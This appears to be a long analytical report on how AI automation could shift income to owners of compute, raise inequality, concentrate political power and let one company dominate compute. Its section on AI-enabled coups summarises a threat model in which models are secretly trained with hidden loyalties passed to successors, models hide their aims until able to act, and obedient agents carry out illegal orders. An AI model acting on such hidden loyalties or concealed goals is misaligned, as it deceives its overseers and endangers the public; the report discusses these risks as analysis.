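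Under full automation, new machines would no longer need people to run them. Returns to capital would therefore stay high no matter how much of it people built, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity between AI and workers is between 1 and about 3. If the elasticity is higher than that, more AI lowers both.

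### Why inequality would keep growing

Capital is distributed much less equally than pay. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

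They expect worse than 0.75, because richer and poorer people own different kinds of capital. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips or run robots. Companies would gain the most from automation, and about 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

After that jump, inequality would keep growing if the rich kept saving a larger share of their income and earning higher returns. Suppose one family earns 20% a year on its wealth and reinvests nine tenths of that income, while another earns 10% and reinvests half. The first family's wealth grows by 18% a year and the second's by 5%, so the ratio between them grows about tenfold in 20 years. In the past, higher wages helped poorer families catch up, but without wages, people who start with no capital would have nothing to save.

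Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn more partly because they can buy into private companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to judge, so it often sells shares first to large investors who can afford to investigate. Some founders still start without wealth and become rich, which breaks up old fortunes. But if AI systems did the founders' work, new companies would belong to whoever already owned the AI.

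This part of the argument now looks weaker than the part about saving. SpaceX and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Trammell himself guessed in an interview with Patel that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole economy. But early investors in the two companies had already made enormous gains by the time they filed.

The essay also assumes that governments don't redistribute the gains through taxes or shared ownership, and that people keep legal control of capital that machines manage. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions, but doubts that human property rights would survive among AIs far more capable than people.

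### Would investors keep building?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could push capital's share of income up to 60% or 70%, but argues that getting close to 100% is much harder. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at everything, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever to get there, and investors will only keep building it while it is profitable.

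A data centre is worth building only if it earns enough each year to cover its loss in value plus a reward to investors for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and Albrecht thinks the most advanced AI hardware could lose about 30% a year. A new data centre would then have to earn at least 33% of its purchase price each year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, investors would stop adding capacity and workers would keep some share of income.

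Data centres currently seem to meet this condition. If a data centre cost $26 billion per gigawatt, as Abilene did, and earns $10–16 billion per gigawatt a year, its annual return after electricity is roughly 37–61%. Other running costs would lower this, and newer chips probably cost more. Chips have also depreciated more slowly than Albrecht assumed. Patel points out that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago. But these returns come during a shortage, so we can't infer from them what a data centre would earn if there were a thousand like Abilene.

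Zvi objects that Albrecht analyses how easily capital can replace labour in a scenario where capital has already replaced it. The objection is partly fair, because if a fixed amount of compute can do each job, as in Restrepo's model, labour's share depends only on how much compute there is. But Restrepo simply assumes that compute keeps growing, so the question of who would pay for the additional compute applies to his model too.

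Thompson and colleagues have a similar worry. They show that the price of microprocessors of a given quality was falling by 48% a year around 2000 but by only 8% a year by 2013. They also cite a study of computer-vision tasks that found people would stay cheaper than AI for decades, even if the AI's cost halved every year. Recent prices have fallen much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of better algorithms. For now, slow cost reductions don't look like a good reason to expect a long delay.

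Even if Albrecht is right, workers could lose most of their current share of income. If building stopped once labour's share had dropped from 60% to 15%, the economy would have stabilised, but owners of capital would receive 85% of its income.

### Lasting demand for human work

People may always want some goods and services to come from other people. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over farm work, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again, with more of the new work valued because a human does it.

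The history of farming is only partly reassuring. Tractors couldn't run a factory or keep accounts, so other work still required people. Under full automation, AI could do the new jobs too.

The preference for humans is a better argument, because it challenges Restrepo's first premise. If customers want a live human singer, no amount of compute can supply one, so nothing caps the singer's pay. Thompson and colleagues say the same of athletes, because fans pay partly to see human struggle. The economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind has found some experimental support for this argument. He told Patel that people paid much more for a human-made art print than for an AI-made one when only one copy existed. With 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. So people may pay extra for a connection with a particular person, which is hard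 to sell in bulk.

In the same interview, Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting what rich societies would buy. The economist might have expected people to get tired of extra horses, yurts and yogurt, and to spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new goods, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. AI might likewise produce things that people want more than human company.

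Much of the economy's income would also go into investment, which wouldn't need people. If owners reinvested 80% of their income and spent 30% of the rest on human services, labour's share of income would be only 6%. But in an economy 100 times as large, workers would still earn ten times as much as they do today. If demand for human work lasts, people could be well paid and still own very little of the economy. Nobody knows how strong that demand will be. Imas says economists lack even basic data on which jobs customers would pay extra to have people do.

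### Which owners would profit

Restrepo counts chips, machines and the energy that runs them as "compute". His model predicts that income will move from workers to the owners of all of these, but doesn't show how those owners will divide it. Profit goes to the owners of whatever stays scarce, which may not be chips.

In Restrepo's model, compute also appears without anyone paying for it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) adds the cost of supplying it, using the formula

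$$X = \kappa\, p^{\eta}$$

where X is the amount of compute supplied, p is its price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure, and η measures how strongly supply responds to price. It follows that suppliers keep a fraction 1/(1 + η) of their revenue as profit, after the cost of the resources they use. If a 1% higher price brings only 1% more compute, they keep half. If it brings 9% more, they keep a tenth. So the owners of compute could receive most of the economy's revenue and still make little profit, if competitors found it easy to build more.

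Nvidia profits most from AI hardware today, but it doesn't own much of it. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up but typical example of a chip that costs a data-centre owner $50,000 once it is inside a server. The server maker gets $10,000, contractors such as TSMC get another $10,000, and Nvidia keeps $30,000 for the design. Nvidia made about $120 billion in pre-tax profit in the United States in the year to January 2026. If Google's and Amazon's chips take enough of its customers, Nvidia will have to charge less. Some of that profit could then move to TSMC, because chip designers would still need its factories.

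Data-centre owners profit during a shortage of compute, particularly those with chips to rent at short notice. When supply catches up, rents will fall towards cost, and old chips will have to compete with new ones that do more work per watt. Long contracts delay the fall in rents for a few years. A site with a power connection should hold its value longer than the chips inside it.

Computing has become less scarce before. In the interview, Trammell gave a pessimistic account of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In this account, the value of a computation has halved every 18 months because people ran out of good uses for it so quickly. Patel added that the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. AI has recently given chips many new uses, but compute will keep its value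 only if people keep finding more.

AI developers might earn more than chip owners. A model costs a lot to train and almost nothing to copy, which usually favours one or two large sellers. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of work by two economists, describes this as a classic natural monopoly, but says competition was still fierce in late 2024. Unlike copies of ordinary software, extra agents also need chip time that the developer has to pay for. Anthropic's compute bill was $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was large enough to help cause an operating loss.

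Imas asks whether AI will be more like electricity or social media. Almost everyone uses electricity, but power companies didn't become especially powerful, and most of the benefit went to the people and firms that use it. With social media, the platforms kept most of the profit. If several developers sell equally good agents, or free models stay only a few months behind, AI will probably be more like electricity.

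Income might instead go to the owners of energy and land. Thompson and colleagues warn that scarce materials such as rare-earth minerals could limit growth however much compute there is. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of resources such as land and energy. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income now, and the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They think this 5% share could stay low for a long time, but expect it to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. Landowners would then eventually get most of the income, and owners of chips would earn only an ordinary return. Either way, workers wouldn't get the income unless they owned land.

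Companies that own several of these assets depend less on which one stays scarce. If chips became cheap and good models didn't, Google would earn less from renting out TPUs but more from Gemini. Oracle mostly rents out chips it bought from Nvidia, so a fall in rents would hurt it badly. OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome cheaper chips, as long as their competitors' agents didn't become just as good.

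## Would owning compute also bring political power?

Owners of compute could receive most of the economy's income and still have to obey the law, as rich people mostly do now, because governments have police and soldiers and cloud companies don't. But a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

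Rulers' power is limited by their need for soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders. If AI agents obeyed whoever ran them, a ruler with enough compute could do without these people. Some researchers worry that a few people would use agents to seize a state suddenly. Others expect most people to lose influence gradually, without anyone planning it.

### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed account of a sudden seizure of power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

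One danger is that leaders will replace their staff with agents loyal only to them. Forethought imagines a military that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The president wouldn't need a fully automated army to stage a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units out of the fight.

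Data centres probably matter less for robot soldiers than for automated officials. A robot in the field would carry many of its own chips, since an enemy could jam its link to a data centre. Replacing officials would take data-centre compute, though perhaps not an enormous amount. The US federal government has roughly two million civilian employees, and by the earlier estimate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could do as many hours of work as 2 to 11 million people. No current model could do all of the federal jobs, however. A president wouldn't have to own the chips, but would need to be sure that nobody could cut off access to them.

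AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to do their normal jobs while secretly working for someone else. In the scenario that most worries Forethought, the head of an AI company has already replaced its engineers with obedient agents and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys one of these models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considered these examples easy to detect, but expected more capable AI to hide its loyalties much better.

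This danger comes from whoever directs the training. At a site like Abilene, that is OpenAI rather than Oracle, which owns the chips. A hidden loyalty is part of the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it. A government could run a company's model on its own chips, in its own data centres, and still not control what the agents did.

Control of compute matters most if a few people have much better AI than everyone else. If many groups had agents equally good at hacking and planning, they could defend themselves against each other. Forethought expects the cost of training and data centres to reduce the number of leading AI projects. A company that was ahead could buy more chips to extend its lead, and its executives could reserve much of that compute for their own use. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each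 copy needed only as much processing as a brain. That is a big assumption, but even a thousandth of that number would be a large secret workforce. It could break into an army's automated weapons, or design new ones without human employees who might warn the public.

### Losing influence without a coup

Governments also have a financial reason to look after people. A state that builds schools gets better-paid workers whose wages it can tax. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that this reason would disappear if agents did the work. They compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can pay for the army and the palace without asking citizens for anything.

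In 2024 the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, and about 11% from taxes on company profits. If labour's share of income fell as far as it does in Restrepo's model, the government would have to raise most of its revenue by taxing companies and their shareholders. A finance minister might then worry more about a dispute with Google than about a million unemployed voters. Drago and Laine expect this effect to be stronger than in oil states, because oil runs out and those states still need people to staff the army and the ministries.

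*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar decline that could happen without a greedy ruler. People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence simply because governments and markets need them. States extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed educated workers and motivated conscripts. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more.

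In their account, each step towards losing it looks sensible. A ministry that uses agents answers letters faster and takes fewer bribes. Crime falls because the police use agents that are good at predicting it. Elections continue, but politicians rely on agents to draft laws and explain existing ones, and the police can stop a protest before it gathers. Companies spend some of their growing profits lobbying against any limit on automation, which makes the process harder to reverse.

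Owners of compute might not keep power in this scenario either. An owner who insisted on reviewing every investment and hiring decision would lose business to one who let agents decide. After some years the owners could be rich but have little idea what their companies were doing. Kulveit and colleagues think most economic activity might eventually serve purposes that no person chose.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because a slow decline gives people time to notice, and for much of it they would still have votes and jobs they could use to stop it.

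In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that AI companies could gain political power by threatening to withdraw their agents. He notes that industrial countries built welfare states partly because they feared revolution by workers. Automation would weaken that threat and give AI companies a similar one. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries all ran on rented agents, the supplier could withdraw them, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. Microsoft's suspension of services to the Indian refiner Nayara was a small example of such a withdrawal. The threat works only if the country can't quickly switch to another supplier, and Carvalho accepts that it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the best models.

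Carvalho calls this future a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible. It begins when governments, desperate for economic growth and afraid of falling behind rivals, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up much of the energy and transport industries, and security agencies become their partners. By then it might be hard to tell whether the companies controlled the government or the government controlled them.

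### What oil has done to democracy

The comparison with oil is useful because we can check it. Political scientists have published hundreds of studies on resource wealth and government since 2001, and many find that oil helps dictatorships last longer. The usual explanations are that rulers with oil money can pay for welfare and repression without taxing people, who might demand a say in return.

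Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, finding no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. They followed each country through time, with data going back to 1800, whereas most earlier studies compared countries with each other over a few decades. Such comparisons can mislead because weak institutions may leave a country dependent on oil by preventing other industries from developing, and the same country may be a dictatorship for reasons unrelated to oil.

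The political scientists Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil had changed during those two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a much larger share. When they allowed for that change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made a transition to democracy less likely since the 1970s, but not before.

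If they are right, the political effect of compute depends on who gets the income from it. That income now goes mostly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that took a large share of it might become independent of its citizens, as Saudi Arabia's did, but one that taxed it lightly would not. But taxing compute heavily is also the obvious way to support people who have lost their wages.

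Norway taxed its oil heavily and remained a democracy. Drago and Laine report that its national fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Botswana also held free elections before diamonds made it rich, and van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, groups it with Norway as a success. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and the president left office peacefully. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

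Dictatorships have also differed in how they use resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, think Oman did better because its rulers faced a serious threat of revolt and built clinics and schools to keep people loyal.

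The evidence on oil income is fairly reassuring for established democracies but worrying for people under dictatorships. It isn't enough to predict what AI would do, because no oil state has been able to replace its soldiers with machines. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got clinics because they could rebel, and a population facing automated police might get much less.

### What AI money did in the 2026 elections

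The first opposing argument is that voters can elect people to tax, regulate or break up any company. The American elections of November 2026 were an early test. By September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report from Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants stricter limits on political money. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in two days that summer, so the industry could afford to give far more.

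Much of the money went to super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and one national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it didn't use the money for elections.

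| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | about $15 million for Alex Bores (Public First); over $8.1 million against (Leading the Future) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First); $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future) | Moskowitz won |
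| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

The Colorado figure comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the others from Sataua.

New York's Democratic primary drew by far the most AI money. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a success, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham, the candidate it was supposed to help. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried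 by 18 points. On the same day, Stan reports, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Elon Musk controls the world's largest AI data centre and spent much more on politics than any AI super PAC. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) cites an estimate by the forecaster Logan Phillips that Musk spent about $450 million in total. More than $200 million of that supported Ken Paxton's campaign for a Senate seat in Texas, which Paxton lost by about ten points.

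These results don't show that money is useless. Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and pro-AI groups had spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million), according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Many of the candidates those groups backed would have lost anyway. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to close general-election races.

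Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats instead. This doesn't change who wins, but it can still be worth doing because a new member of Congress may remember who helped and may fear a well-funded challenger next time. It also produces an impressive win rate. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) looks at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods AI groups copied. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidate was already the favourite in 74 of these, and it won only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

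Money may buy more influence over officials than over voters. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' large donations to Trump's inauguration in 2025 gave them influence over policy. Federal policy did move the way Leading the Future's donors wanted, including the executive order against state AI laws. But the administration also wanted to beat China in AI and had tied its economic record to the industry, so it might have done the same without the donations. Rich people may also find it easier to block a policy than to elect a senator. A proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election.

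### Force and rivalry

Even very rich owners can't usually command force. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man, controlled the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. Security agents arrested him on his plane that October. He spent ten years in prison, and the state oil company Rosneft ended up with most of Yukos. Companies that have overturned a government's decision have generally needed another government's help. When Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's fields in 1951, the company couldn't get them back by itself. American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow the prime minister two years later.

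A data centre is at least as easy to seize as an oil field. Its location is known, it can't be moved abroad, and it stops working if its electricity is cut. A government that still has loyal police also has many legal ways to control the data centre's owner.

Rival owners can check each other too. Google, the largest, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If its leaders tried to use their agents to take over the United States, then Microsoft, Amazon and the government would have strong reasons to defend themselves and agents to do it with. The industry doesn't act as one, as shown by the two networks that spent $23 million against each other in one New York primary. Still, owners might unite where they want the same thing, such as on how heavily to tax compute. Rivalry also gives less protection against a slow loss of influence, because competition pushes each owner to automate.

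### Checks that depend on people

Voters, courts and armies restrain the powerful only because other people cooperate. Officials have to count the votes, and soldiers have to refuse to help a loser who won't leave. Judges rely on officers to enforce their orders against a company or a president. Forethought says coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI agents did all these jobs, each check would depend on who the agents obeyed.

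At the end of 2026, people still fill nearly all police and military jobs, so an owner of compute who defied the government would probably lose. Automating those jobs would first benefit whoever already commands the police and soldiers, usually a head of state. Owners of compute would gain political power later or less directly, if the state came to depend on agents that only they could supply or if those agents were secretly loyal to them. A president and the head of an AI company working together would be more dangerous than either alone, because the president has authority over the army and the company head decides how to train the agents.

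Agents could, however, be trained to refuse illegal orders. Human soldiers have often followed terrible orders, and such agents might be harder to bribe or frighten than an officer. Forethought expects pressure on developers to build military systems that put the law first, and thinks that rules and audits could make the risk of a coup very low. But generals may not want weapons that can refuse orders, and it is hard to specify when refusal is right. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts might disagree about what the law requires, and which side the agents obeyed would depend on how their developer had trained them.

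## Could one company come to hold most of the world's compute?

No company is close to a majority yet. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used roughly a tenth of the compute in operation. But the world total roughly tripled during 2025, so a company that grew much faster than the rest could gain a large share within a few years.

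### How a lead could grow

A developer with better models wins more customers, spends their money on compute, and uses the compute to build even better models. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), You and Bye of Epoch AI call this the "compute feedback loop". OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion a year by August.

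Yet the loop didn't keep OpenAI in the lead. At the end of 2025, it had more than twice Anthropic's revenue and nearly 50% more compute. By the end of July, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Coding agents had become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of spending. Much of it went to Anthropic, whose well-timed product outweighed OpenAI's advantage in compute.

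Anthropic's success then left it short of compute. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that frequent outages drove some of Anthropic's business customers to competitors. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that buying too much shrinks their profit margins, while buying too little sends customers elsewhere. So when a leading developer runs short, some of the revenue that would have widened its lead pays for its rivals' compute instead.

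The loop would also weaken if customers stopped paying much more for better models. If revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy, and they aren't sure whether the 2026 burst of growth will last or fade as the one after ChatGPT's launch did.

### Growing a third faster than everyone else

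In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated how quickly a difference in growth could change who has the compute. Suppose two developers start with 20% of the world total, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after t years it is

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

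| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the two developers | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The two developers' combined share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year, but neither would have a majority. If they started equal and grew equally fast, each would have 42% after five years, and together they would hold all of the world's compute about seven months later. After that, one could grow faster than the world total only if the other's share shrank.

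The supply of chips would slow them down before then. A small developer can quadruple its compute by renting a larger share of what the world builds. Once two developers use most of the world's compute, they can quadruple their own only if the world's total quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that world spending on AI chips and data centres, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, would then have to more than double every year, even though chips are getting cheaper. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion a year, about 7% of today's world economy.

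Chip factories would have to keep up too. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected chip output to grow by about 65% a year through 2027, limited by the supply of fast memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. After that, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to cut growth to about 25% a year.

Actual growth rates differ somewhat from the illustration. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts world growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li found only 2.6-fold growth in the latest year. If each developer's compute grew as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and the world's grew 2.6-fold, Anthropic would double its share in about 19 months and OpenAI in nearly five years. This projection assumes that Anthropic can repeat an extraordinary year several times. It also probably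 overstates the growth of Anthropic's compute, which rising rents have likely kept below the growth of its spending.

### If AI takes over AI research

A developer might get ahead much more suddenly if its agents could do the work of AI researchers. If they made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. The developer's agents would probably also earn more from each hour of chip time, so it could outbid other companies for existing capacity without waiting for new factories.

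Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent one company from gaining a sudden lead. Developers have to test new training methods to find out whether they work, sometimes on thousands of chips. If a project takes five weeks of human work and five weeks of computing, agents that do the human work in a day would only cut the total time by about half. People who expect a sudden lead reply that better researchers would need less computing, because they could test ideas on smaller models, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early.

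In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute. One analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means that extra researchers could largely make up for scarce chips. When they allowed for the fact that useful experiments get bigger as the leading models do, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that a million extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve very little. The data aren't enough to show which estimate is right.

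Dean wrote his forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and he expected experiments to become a bottleneck. By late 2027, the leading developer in the scenario uses only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because more of them would have too little compute to work with. It uses another 35% for their experiments. That is about 22 times as much compute for experiments as in 2026, yet Dean forecasts research going 2,000 times as fast as it would without AI. Most of the speed-up would have to come from agents learning far more from each experiment than people do, which may be possible but is a lot to assume.

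AI already does a good deal of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 26% figure. But when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

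So far, neither of the two leading developers seems to be far ahead of the other. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have used them to solve hard mathematical problems.

Which companies could gain a large lead also depends on the disputed question of whether experiments limit the pace of research. If they do, the companies with the most compute will have an advantage in research as well. If they don't, a developer with much less compute could take the lead first and get the chips afterwards.

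### Keeping the best models for internal use

A developer could also build a lead without selling its best model. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, mainly because many of them doubt the companies can release such models safely. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but said it might slow down or hold back.

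In August, Anthropic was already using one such model, "Model 2", heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model was a noticeable improvement but not a large one, and Anthropic said it routinely trains models that it doesn't intend to release.

Holding back a model costs revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would have to keep selling something, such as an older model. Google could hold back more easily because adverts pay for many of its chips. Some people in the industry suggest that developers could sell products based on their best models without offering the models themselves. They could then end up competing with their own customers. For example, Anthropic might rent agents to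 a software firm and also sell a rival program, written by better agents than the firm could rent.

Secrecy would also make a lead harder to measure. Competitors and governments can test a public model on the day it comes out, but they would have to rely on leaks or the company's word to judge an internal one.

### The *AI 2027* forecast so far

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, which makes it possible to check the early part.

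| Measure | Dean's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, 16 million probably running |
| Leading developer's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI planned about $50 billion |
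| Leading developer earns $50 billion a year | end of 2026 | Anthropic passed this rate by the end of July |
| Part of compute that serves customers, 2025 | 30% | about half at OpenAI |
| Google's share of owned compute | falls from 21% to 18% by the end of 2027 | about 25% at the end of 2025 |

Dean's totals have been impressively accurate, and revenue has come sooner than he predicted. He was less accurate about how companies would divide the compute, underestimating both Google's holding and how much compute customers would use. He also expected that in 2027 developers would delay releasing their best models so they could use them for research. Some delays came sooner, but OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities.

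The forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027 also looks reachable, since the stock would need to grow only about 2.2-fold a year from its 2025 level. The boldest prediction, about how fast automated research will progress, is for 2027 and remains untested.

Even in this scenario, the leading developer uses only about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2027. It gets far ahead because its AI researchers improve its models quickly. A company might therefore dominate AI long before it held most of the world's compute.

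### Which company could get there first

Google is the closest to a majority. If its compute grew a third faster than the world total, its share would rise from a quarter to half in about two and a half years. At the same rate, OpenAI would need more than five years and Anthropic more than six. But Google isn't growing that much faster than its main competitors. It plans to spend about 2.2 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, compared with about 1.9 times for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. With that smaller lead in growth, Google would need almost five years to reach half.

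Google's own chips, called TPUs, may speed this up. Dean estimated that Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI paid $36,000–39,000. He expected most of this advantage to disappear in 2025 as the others bought newer Nvidia chips, but Google's supply has since grown quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter. If Gemini became the model most companies wanted, Google could also use the chips it now rents to others.

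Microsoft and Amazon have the data centres but rely heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic for demand. They would gain most if models became interchangeable, because customers would then choose a supplier based on price and spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic need their agents to be clearly better than the alternatives. As long as they are, chip owners can earn more by renting to them than by running anything else, and one of the two could come to use a very large share of compute while owning little of it.

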